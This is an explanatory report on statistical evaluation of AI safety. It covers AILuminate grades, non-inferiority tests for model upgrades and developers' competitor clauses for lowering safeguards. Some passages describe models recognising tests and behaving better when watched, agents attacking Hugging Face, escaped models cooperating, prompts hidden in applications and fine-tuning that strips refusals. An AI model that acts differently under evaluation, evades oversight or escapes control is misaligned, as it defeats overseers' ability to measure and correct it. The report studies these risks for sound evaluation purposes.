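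| Fair | 2 | Ministral 8B and Mistral Large without the filter |
| Poor | 1 | OLMo 7b |

Twelve of the 15 are graded Good or better. OLMo 7b, an older model with less safety training, is included as a control to show how hard the test is. The two Mistral models each rose one grade when the company's filter checked their output, so a grade describes the whole product and not only the model inside it.

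MLCommons warns that a good grade means a system's risk is no higher than that of today's accessible models, "not that it is risk free". Vidgen and colleagues thought the earlier v0.5 benchmark could show that a system was unsafe but not that it was safe. These warnings are in some tension with the aim of helping people decide whether to release a system.

The evaluator may be part of the reason no system was graded Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues tuned it to miss few violations, so it wrongly flags many acceptable replies. If it flagged 1% of acceptable replies, a perfectly safe system would have a measured violation rate of 1% and could never be graded Excellent. False alarms were common in v0.5, which used a single evaluator model. When people checked 660 replies that it had flagged as unsafe, they found 302 were acceptable.

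Ghosh and colleagues are only partly right that relative grades suffer less from this problem because the reference's score has the same bias. The unknown factor *k* in the earlier calculation cancelled because it multiplied both rates, but false alarms add to them. If a system has a true rate of 1.9% and the reference has a true rate of 0.5%, the true S* is 3.8, which is Poor. If the evaluator also flags 1% of acceptable replies, the measured rates are about 2.9% and 1.5%, and S* falls to 1.9, which is Fair. False alarms pull every system's S* towards 1, which is in the middle of the Good band.

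The latest results, from the Jailbreak Benchmark, are much worse, but they are not comparable with those in version 1.0 because MLCommons used only requests that had already drawn unsafe replies from at least two of 12 systems. Across the eight systems tested, the violation rate was 11.08% on plain requests and 18.65% under attack. For violent crimes, it rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. Each system received just 264 plain requests, so a single violation gives a rate of 0.38% and rules out a grade of Excellent.

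Three of the large systems had lower violation rates under attack than on plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these systems recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or gave replies that the evaluator could not decode.

Their evaluator is also less reliable. On a sample labelled by people, it passed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable replies. The second figure can't hold across the whole test, because the evaluator would then have reported an overall violation rate of at least 37.9%. Its accuracy must therefore vary with the kind of reply. Maple and colleagues accept that such errors may not cancel out when systems are compared, but they consider the evaluator stable enough for relative grades.

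### Replacing or keeping the reference

The successor's 1.9% rate is graded Good against a 2% reference. If small open models improve and MLCommons replaces the reference with one at 0.5%, the same system has an S* of 3.8 and its grade falls to Poor. A reference rate of about 1.27% would be enough to lower it to Fair. The system itself hasn't changed, so a buyer who sees only the grade could mistake improvement in other models for a decline in the product.

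If MLCommons never replaces the reference, the system keeps its Good grade even if every competitor reduces its violation rate to 0.2%. Grades from different years stay comparable, but a Good grade no longer means that a system is competitive, and a fault that was normal when MLCommons chose the reference remains acceptable.

Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and so raise the standard, but they set no date for recalculating it. Under their rules, when MLCommons retires a version of the benchmark, anyone who publishes results from that version must declare them obsolete and unfit for decisions about safety. A grade therefore stays valid until MLCommons retires the version, which may be long after better models have appeared. In mid-2026 MLCommons still offered version 1.0 as its safety benchmark, with the same grading scale.

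Later grades suggest that MLCommons had not reapplied its definition of the reference when it graded Phi 4. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists both Gemma 2 9b and Phi 4 as Very Good. Phi 4 is an open Microsoft model with about 14 billion parameters, so it counts as accessible, as Gemma 2 9b does. But under the definition in version 1.0, one of the two best accessible systems must have an S* of exactly 1, which is only Good.

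Reapplying it would at least halve the reference rate, because both models have at most half as many violations as the old reference. Every other system's S* would at least double, and any system with an S* of 0.75 or more would lose its Good grade.

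## How can one show that a new model is no worse than the old one?

System cards and benchmark grades both compare measured violation rates, which vary by chance. Take the company whose deployed model gives 20 bad answers in 1,000 test conversations and whose new model gives 19. The measured difference is −0.1 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from about −1.3 to +1.1 points. The new model's true rate may be lower than the old model's, or it may be a point higher.

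### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A developer could check whether the new model's rate is significantly higher than the old one's and release the model if it isn't. OpenAI's label "comparable" on Production Benchmarks reflects a check of this kind. But a test that is too small can miss a difference.

Suppose the new model's true rate is 3%, compared with 2% for the old model. The usual significance test would miss this increase about 83% of the time with 500 conversations per model, but less than 1% of the time with 10,000 per model. If a non-significant result counted as a pass, a developer that only wanted to pass would do best to test as little as possible. *Making 'null effects' informative*, an article on statistical method, describes it as a common mistake to read a non-significant result as the absence of an effect.

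Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated release decisions for a new model that had to stay within a limit in each of 32 categories and slightly exceeded it in one. A rule of "release unless we detect harm" let the model through in 99.7% of 20,000 trials. A non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the model is within the limit, let it through in 2.6%.

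The model in this simulation only narrowly broke the limit (its score fell by 0.022 when 0.02 was allowed), so a much worse model would pass the first rule far less often. The effect of the number of categories is more worrying. With a single category, the first rule passed the model 92.7% of the time. Statisticians require stronger evidence of harm when they test many categories at once, to avoid false alarms caused by chance, but under this rule that precaution makes a harmful model easier to release.

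### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new model is unacceptably worse, and the developer has to disprove it. The developer first chooses a non-inferiority margin δ, the largest worsening that it will still count as "no worse". If p_old and p_new are the true violation rates, the two hypotheses are:

H0: p_new − p_old ≥ δ

H1: p_new − p_old < δ

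With a one-sided error of 5%, the developer may reject H0 only if the upper confidence limit for the difference lies below the margin δ. If the new model gives 19 bad answers and the old one gives 20, that limit is about +0.9 percentage points. With a margin of 0.5 points, the new model fails the test even though it did slightly better than the old one. A small test now counts against the developer because it gives a wide interval.

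The number of conversations needed follows from a standard formula. Zarathu, which publishes a sample-size calculator, gives it for success rates. For violation rates, with n separate conversations per model, it becomes

n = [p_new(1 − p_new) + p_old(1 − p_old)] × (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / (δ − (p_new − p_old))²

Here α is the chance of passing a model that is worse by exactly the margin, 1 − β is the power (the chance of passing a model that has the assumed rates), and the z values come from the normal distribution. Suppose both models have a true rate of 2%, the margin is 0.5 points, α is 5% and the power is 80%. Then

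n = 0.0392 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.005² ≈ 9,700

If the successor's true rate is 1.9%, about 6,600 conversations per model are enough, because its rate is further below the margin. With only 500 per model, if both models scored 2%, the 95% interval for the difference between their rates would be about plus or minus 1.7 points, so the company couldn't rule out that the violation rate had nearly doubled.

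Halving the margin requires four times as many conversations, because the number needed grows with the square of the precision. The last column of the table reflects a saving explained below.

| Margin | Separate conversations for each model | Same conversations for both models, half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 points | 9,700 | 4,900 |
| 0.2 points | 60,600 | 30,900 |
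| 0.1 points | 242,000 | 124,000 |

The formula doesn't determine what the margin should be. *Lost at C* (2022), a study of whether an AI assistant makes programmers write less secure code, used a margin of 10%, meaning at most 10% more vulnerabilities per line than programmers produced without help. The researchers published their data so that organisations that preferred a different margin could apply their own. For a violation rate of 2%, a 10% margin is 0.2 percentage points, which would take about 60,600 conversations per model to test. A wider margin would take fewer, but the margin is a kind of specification limit and should depend on how much extra misconduct is tolerable.

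Zhang and colleagues warn that testing many versions of a model makes it more likely that an unacceptable one will pass. They simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too bad and tested them, allowing a 5% chance of wrongly passing each one. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. They recommend choosing one candidate on development data, testing it once on fresh data and keeping the old model if it fails.

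This caution also blocks good models. When Zhang and colleagues applied their procedure to small programs that recognise handwritten digits, it rejected every proposed replacement, including some that were more accurate on average than the original. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit, far too few for a margin of three points.

### Rare failures

For severe misconduct, a developer may want to show that the rate is below some very low value, regardless of the old model's rate. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n ≈ 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials if the model never fails, or about 4,700 if it fails once.

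AILuminate's top grade requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less, but the benchmark has only 1,000 prompts for each hazard. Even a perfect score on one hazard is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. The full set of 12,000 prompts can show a rate below 0.1% only if the system gives six or fewer violating replies, although the grade allows twelve.

No feasible test of this kind can rule out the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues, who developed OpenAI's replay method, give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate afterwards, but that works only if someone knows which conversations are risky.

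### Paired and related prompts

The calculation of 9,700 assumes that the two models are tested on different conversations. Testing both on the same conversations usually requires fewer, because some conversations are hard for any model, and failures that both models share cancel in the comparison. Only conversations that exactly one model fails add noise.

In the earlier example, the old model and its successor each failed 20 of 1,000 conversations but had only ten of these failures in common. So in 20 conversations, or 2% of the total, one model failed and the other didn't. At that rate, about 4,900 shared conversations would be enough for a margin of 0.5 points. If the models had 16 of their 20 failures in common, about 2,000 would be enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluation, recommends that developers publish the standard error of each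 difference and the correlation between the two models' scores, which would let readers judge small differences for themselves.

Related prompts have the opposite effect. If a developer writes six versions of one question, a model that fails the first will often fail the other five, so the six replies contain less information than six unrelated ones. The usual correction multiplies the required number of replies by

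1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their results. With six versions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3.5, and the 9,700 replies per model become about 34,000.

Many published results don't account for this. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, reports that standard errors can be more than three times as large when the calculation accounts for repeated answers to the same item. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a finding that the errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If an error is half its true size, the developer needs four times as much data as it thinks.

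### Tests that cannot tell good models from bad

A large sample does not help if the test can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. Medical researchers call this ability assay sensitivity. *Through the looking glass*, an article on non-inferiority trials in medicine, explains why these trials are vulnerable when they lack it. If a trial meant to show that a new drug is better can't detect differences, it will probably fail, which alerts the researchers to a possible problem. A non-inferiority trial with the same defect may succeed. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if even 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8 and 10%.

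A weak grader causes a similar problem in AI testing. If it misses half of all violations, a one-point rise in the true violation rate is measured as half a point. A saturated test also hides differences.

One precaution is to include a model that should fail, as MLCommons did with OLMo 7b. Kaplan does this more systematically. He first compares two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. He then trains copies of the model on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all, to see how large a change he can detect with his questions. When he detects no change, he reports how large a change he could have missed.

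Kaplan's experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, shows that a single comparison can mislead. With reasoning on, copies trained on up to 75% harmful advice answered much like a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same copies behaved worse the more harmful advice they had been trained on. A company that tested only with reasoning on could conclude that the model was no worse, even though it would behave worse for customers who turned reasoning off to save money. Kaplan tested only two small models and damaged them deliberately, so we don't know how often ordinary updates have this effect.

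Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, and 5.38% of those from real use. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that its alignment was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. Results from replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real use on all the measures.

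A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. Kaplan cites work in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. In his own experiment, the questions that looked most like tests showed as much change as the others. But other researchers have trained a model to behave differently when it recognises a test, and one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model it was testing seemed to know it was being evaluated.

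The error can be large. Suppose the old model never recognises a test and has a violation rate of 2%. Its successor has a rate of 3% in real use, but recognises 40% of the test conversations and commits no violations in those. Its measured rate is therefore 1.8%, and with 9,700 conversations per model it would easily pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.5 percentage points. A larger sample would not remove this error and would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

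### When nobody knows the right answer

All these methods assume that a grader can recognise a violation. But a company that wants to replace human work with AI sometimes has no reliable record of how often the humans were right. The true outcome may be unknowable, years away, too expensive to establish, or something the company prefers not to record. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Australia's CSIRO research agency, is meant for such cases.

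MARIA replaces accuracy with three kinds of comparison. Predictability is how consistently a system responds when a case is repeated or reworded. Capability covers benchmark scores, speed, cost and agreement with human reviewers. Interaction dominance compares how the systems perform in games against each other, such as trying to change each other's beliefs. One system counts as better only if it is no worse on every chosen dimension and better on at least one. If neither meets this standard, the two are incomparable.

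Chen and colleagues applied the first two kinds to a proposal to replace a human reviewer with a language model in an organisation where two people score each application and a third steps in when they disagree widely. Human and AI reviewers were each consistent but scored at different levels, and human–AI pairs generally agreed less than human pairs. The AI's scores also seemed to shift results slightly in favour of large vendors. Using the model brought new security risks, such as instructions hidden in an application to manipulate it.

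These are useful to know before replacing a reviewer, but they don't show which reviewer is right. A system that always makes the same mistake scores well on consistency. If the human reviewers share a prejudice, an AI that lacks it will look worse because it disagrees with them. Chen and colleagues also assume that the existing process's risk is tolerable and that the AI adds no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards. An organisation that is unsure about either assumption needs other evidence. MARIA can reveal that something has changed, and the organisation can then use its limited expert time on the cases where the systems disagree.

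### Many small steps

Even a valid non-inferiority test permits some decline. If ten successive models each pass despite being worse than the last by the full 0.5-point margin, the violation rate rises from 2% to 7%. This is the extreme case, because a test with a 5% error rate would pass a model at the margin only one time in twenty. But with a very large test, a model that is 0.4 points worse would usually pass, and ten such steps would raise the rate to 6%.

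When an effective treatment exists, giving patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers test a new drug against the current one. The new drug may be slightly less effective and still become the standard for the next trial. If this repeats, effectiveness can decline from trial to trial, which medical researchers call biocreep.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often this process leads to the approval of a nearly useless drug. The first drug in each series beat a placebo and reduced the rate of bad outcomes by a third. Each of the ten drugs that followed had to retain at least half of the current standard's effect. When each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, an ineffective drug was approved in at most 6% of the simulated series, and in most settings in fewer than 1%.

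The results were worse when the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell steadily over the series. An ineffective drug then won approval in up to 16.3% of series, and larger trials gave less protection than before. In one setting, the share of series in which an ineffective drug won approval rose from zero to 23% when new drugs were typically a little worse than the standard at the time. AI models may resemble this last case because developers often build each one on its predecessor, although they also train new models to correct known faults.

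Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015), in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, found that the risk can be great even when drugs work equally well from trial to trial. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted only drugs with almost no effect, but Odem-Davis and Fleming also counted as harmful a drug that lost a meaningful part of the standard's effect, such as a weaker antibiotic for pneumonia. This stricter criterion is the better guide for behaviour thresholds, since a rise in a behaviour's rate from 2% to 4% matters long before a model becomes useless.

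The margins that researchers choose may offer little protection against degradation. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins of 174 real trials. They assumed that 69% of the new treatments were truly worse than the old ones, if only slightly. For the median trial, a treatment that passed would then have had a 56% chance of being worse. Under a more optimistic assumption, the margins offered more protection.

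The usual remedy is a fixed comparator. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials, not just on the latest comparison between two drugs. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every model with one fixed reference, or setting a limit on the total decline. If the company compared all ten successors with the original 2% model and kept the 0.5-point margin, any model with a true rate of 2.5% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing, however many releases came before it.

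The company would have to keep the original model and run it on current prompts rather than reuse its old score, because people's requests change and a model that failed 2% of conversations two years ago might fail 4% today. A fixed comparator can also become too lenient as models improve. For a similar reason, Odem-Davis and Fleming recommend comparing new drugs with the best available treatment. A developer could combine the two approaches by rerunning the same comparator on current prompts until another model proves better. In the sandbox test of Claude Mythos 5.2, the comparator would then have been Opus 5.5 rather than Mythos 5.2's direct predecessor, which did much worse.

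## May a company lower its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker?

Comparing a new model with the best one available makes a standard stricter, but a company can also use comparisons to relax its standard. Suppose a competitor sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anyone the company turns away can go to the competitor, so the company's safeguards may prevent little harm. Several developers have written some version of this argument into their safety policies.

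By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. In the GovAI brief on competitors, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, refer explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The policies concern harms such as biological attacks, but a company could also defend its rate of ordinary faults, such as unacceptable answers in 2% of test conversations, by comparing it with competitors' rates.

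### What the policies allow

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained a narrow exception. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments.

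In October 2024 Anthropic introduced a much broader clause. It said Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and urge the US government to regulate. The 2023 exception was meant to help stop a catastrophe, while the 2024 clause relies on the claim that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be "small". Anthropic kept the clause in its May 2025 version.

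Version 3.0, from February 2026, changed how the policy takes competitors into account. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. It dropped its commitment to pause development and turned some demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including RAND Security Level 4, a standard for protecting models from theft. Because Anthropic has not promised to adopt these measures alone, it does not need an exception to go without them.

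GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The company also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same, so a competitor can now raise Anthropic's standard too. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still had an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework, whose first version, from 2023, did not mention competitors' safeguards. Under this section, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly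 and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that month.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), does not mention the competitor clause. The clause appears to still be in effect. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework and linked to its April 2025 announcement, and no replacement seems to have appeared by the end of November.

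OpenAI also wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has no clause about competitors. Under this framework, if a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. But the Preparedness Framework also remains in force.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a clause under which its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted the clause in September but kept a narrower provision on security, which allows it to reduce the recommended protection for a model whose abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. It also argues that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

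Meta makes the comparison part of the threshold itself. Under its February 2025 policy, thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model reaches the critical level only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, still quoted this wording in its December 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

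Read literally, Meta's definition could exempt two dangerous models because each is an alternative to the other. If either model could give a terrorist all the help needed for an attack, neither would reach the critical level, because the attack would still be possible with the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

Microsoft and Amazon refer to competitors less directly. Microsoft's comparison with available tools includes open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, and its example of a tool is internet search. A competitor's model might also count, but Amazon does not say so.

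Some thresholds use baselines that a competitor cannot change. According to METR, Google DeepMind measures the extra harm from weapons relative to a world without generative AI, and OpenAI measures the help a novice receives relative to the tools available in 2021. A competitor's new release does not affect whether a model crosses these thresholds, but under OpenAI's clause it can affect which safeguards OpenAI then requires.

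### Whether a company has used such a clause

No company appears to have announced that it lowered a safeguard under one of these clauses. This is some evidence that OpenAI has not done so, since it promised to acknowledge any adjustment. It is weaker evidence about Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which make the comparison as part of their ordinary risk assessments and may not announce the result separately.

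Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, cites the Financial Times as reporting in November that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The article's opening summary doesn't identify the part or mention competitors' safeguards, so it is unclear whether the activation had anything to do with them.

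A company can also rewrite its policy so that it no longer needs an exception. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised version 3 of Anthropic's policy for abandoning the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly precautions the company had taken, including strict filtering of biological content and a delay to its Mythos model. These precautions are evidence that Anthropic still makes sacrifices for safety, but they do not restore the commitments.

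OpenAI's most visible decisions in 2026 made its safeguards stricter. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI presents the pause as a sacrifice it made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

### The case for lowering safeguards

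Suppose a company's safeguards stop 1,000 people a year from getting dangerous help. If an equally capable model without safeguards is easy to find, 950 of them might get the same help there. The safeguards would then prevent 50 people from getting help, although the company pays the full cost of stopping 1,000. More generally, if a share *q* of those who are refused get equivalent help elsewhere, then

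people prevented from getting help = people refused × (1 − *q*)

As *q* approaches 1, the benefit of the safeguards approaches zero.

Safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, although this varies widely. It also reports that strengthening the security of its research environments led to large costs and delays. Safeguards can burden legitimate users too, for example when a filter stops a biologist from getting help with ordinary work.

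If strict safeguards make a careful company's product slower or more expensive, some customers may move to a competitor with weaker ones. The strict safeguards could then increase total harm. Anthropic makes a related argument about development, that falling behind less careful companies would be bad for safety. A company that is no longer at the frontier may also have less influence over how others behave.

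The argument is particularly plausible for theft. A thief who wants a model with a given ability needs only one copy, so protecting one model achieves less if an equivalent is available to download. Williams and colleagues point to similar reasoning in biosecurity, where another laboratory may add little risk by working with a virus that several others already study. But those laboratories work under strict regulation.

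A company that saves money by weakening its safeguards can lose other benefits. Williams and colleagues explain that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that stricter standards can prepare a company for future regulation. A company worried about competitors can instead support common safety standards. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants such standards so that companies that take more precautions are not at a disadvantage.

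Safeguards may be worth keeping even if they prevent only a small share of the harm. The company might reasonably spend its money elsewhere if the 50 people in the example wanted help with minor fraud, but stopping 50 people from making biological weapons could justify almost any spending on monitoring. Anthropic's 2024 clause described the company's own addition to the risk as small, but a small part of a very large risk can still be unacceptable. A comparison with a competitor can't settle whether the safeguards are worth keeping, because that depends on how much harm those 50 people would do.

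### What a company can learn about a competitor

Before relying on the argument, a company has to establish that the competitor's model has the same dangerous ability, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues find serious difficulties with each of these three steps and note that the companies' policies don't explain how to carry them out.

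Developers struggle to measure dangerous abilities even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A developer knows less about a competitor's model, and public claims about that model may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Developers can help each other by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

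OpenAI's recent proposal for common capability limits shows how hard the comparison is. According to InfoCom, the company wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between labs and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code.

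Safeguards are harder to compare because many are invisible from outside. A competitor may monitor accounts, restrict access or remove dangerous material from the training data, and it may keep these measures secret for security reasons. A tester who gets a harmful answer from the competitor's model does not know whether the competitor would have closed the account after ten more. Two companies can also achieve the same protection with different techniques.

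OpenAI's account of its pause illustrates the problem. If OpenAI does not know whether other laboratories have comparable standards, it would find it hard to confirm rigorously that a particular competitor's safeguards are weaker. It would probably need the competitor's help or extensive testing to do so.

A company that overestimates the competitor's abilities or underestimates the competitor's safeguards will conclude that its own safeguards matter less than they do. Williams and colleagues warn that bias and commercial pressure make such errors more likely. The uncertainty also compounds. If a company is 80% confident in each of the three steps, and the chances of error are independent, it can be only about 51% confident that all three are right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

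### Whether misuse would stay the same

Even with accurate information about the competitor, the company needs to know *q*, the share of people it refuses who would get equivalent help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues examine three conditions that would have to hold for total misuse to stay the same.

If a company with a well-known chatbot lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's, it may help people who would never have found the competitor's less familiar model. People who want dangerous help may not know that the competitor's model can provide it, since the public often has little information about dangerous abilities, and some will use whichever product is best known.

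Switching must also be easy. Williams and colleagues think it usually is, but not always. Someone who uses one company's chatbot may have trouble running a large open-weight model, which needs expensive hardware and technical skill. A safeguard may therefore stop an amateur even if a well-equipped group could avoid it, so *q* differs between kinds of attacker. The company would need to estimate *q* for the people it most wants to stop.

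Finally, a second model must add nothing for someone who already has the first. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely because models have different strengths. One might be better at planning an experiment and another at finding out why it failed. Someone could also use a strong model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task and an unprotected one for the parts that the strong model refuses. The competitor's model then makes the company's safeguards more valuable, because they keep attackers from adding the company's model to the competitor's.

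OpenAI's clause can apply once the company has confirmed that another developer has built a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, even if that developer has not released it. Anthropic's 2024 clause also covered a developer that was about to pass a threshold. But attackers can't switch to an unreleased model unless it is stolen, so the argument from substitution does not apply. If OpenAI applies its condition on overall risk strictly, that condition should prevent it from using such a model to justify weaker protection against misuse.

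### Accidents and loss of control

The argument is much weaker when a model causes harm without anyone intending it. False medical advice from one chatbot can harm a person even if another chatbot also gives false advice. Williams and colleagues expect such harms, including worsened mental illness and encouragement of suicide, to grow with the number of people exposed to unsafe models.

Suppose the company whose model gives an unacceptable answer in 2% of conversations handles ten million conversations a month, while a competitor with a 4% rate handles five million. Each model gives 200,000 unacceptable answers a month. The company then relaxes its safeguards until its rate reaches 3.9%, still slightly better than the competitor's. Its own unacceptable answers rise to 390,000, and the total rises from 400,000 to 590,000. Even if all the competitor's users moved to the company, the total would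 be 585,000.

This change would meet a requirement to stay more protective than the competitor but break a requirement that total harm not rise meaningfully, so OpenAI was right to include both conditions in its clause. A competitor's higher rate of lying to users, or of other ordinary misconduct, gives a company almost no reason to accept a higher rate of its own.

Similar reasoning applies to models that might escape human control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a risky model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. A second such model would roughly double the chance that at least one event occurs. If *n* models each have an independent probability *p*, the chance of at least one event is

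1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, this is 1.99% for two models and about 9.6% for ten. The total would rise less if the models tended to fail in the same circumstances, and could rise more if escaped models helped each other, for instance by exchanging code. In either case, another risky model still adds to the risk.

### Legal responsibility

A company that lowers its safeguards may also be liable for the resulting harm, even if someone else would have caused it anyway. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, because exposure at the others would have made the worker ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine responsible.

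Two AI companies whose models both helped with an attack could use the same defence, and courts might reject it for the same reason. A company that had removed a safeguard it once used would be in a particularly weak position, because it would struggle to claim that the risk was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues raise this as a possibility, without a full legal analysis. They also expect that lowering safeguards could damage public trust in the industry.

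### Open-weight models

Comparison with existing models is especially important for open-weight releases. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor users or take the model back, and others can remove its safeguards. The decision to release the model therefore depends heavily on what it adds to the tools people already have.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend comparing each release with existing tools and with proprietary models. If the release only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible, they consider the added risk minimal. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in the rules. It scales the precautions to the model's distance from the best closed models:

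| Abilities compared with the best closed models | Recommended precautions |
|---|---|
| Higher | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring |
| About equal | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below | Simpler tests and self-governance by the community and industry |

The comparison has to use the model that attackers could make from the released one. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers simulate attacks in which someone retrains or edits the model to bring out its most dangerous abilities. A few steps of further training can often remove a model's tendency to refuse. A skilled team can then publish the altered version, which makes switching easier for anyone with the hardware to run it, including people who could never have produced it themselves.

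However, the table compares models by ability, while marginal risk depends on what attackers can actually use. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding security flaws and ways to exploit them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these were previously unknown. An open-weight model with the same skill would be "about equal" in the table, but its marginal risk would be very large because anyone able to run it could use that skill.

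The table's testing requirements also change as the best closed models improve. A model that needed standard tests last year may be "well below" those models this year and need only simplified tests, although it can do the same damage. Better defences might justify the change, but progress in closed models doesn't show that defences have improved.

Tse and colleagues limit these problems with thresholds that don't depend on competitors. If a model crosses one of their "red lines", such as those for biological or cyber threats, the developer must reassess it before release, whatever other models can do. They want stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer has fewer safeguards once the weights are released. They also recommend periodic reviews of cumulative risk, to guard against risk creep.

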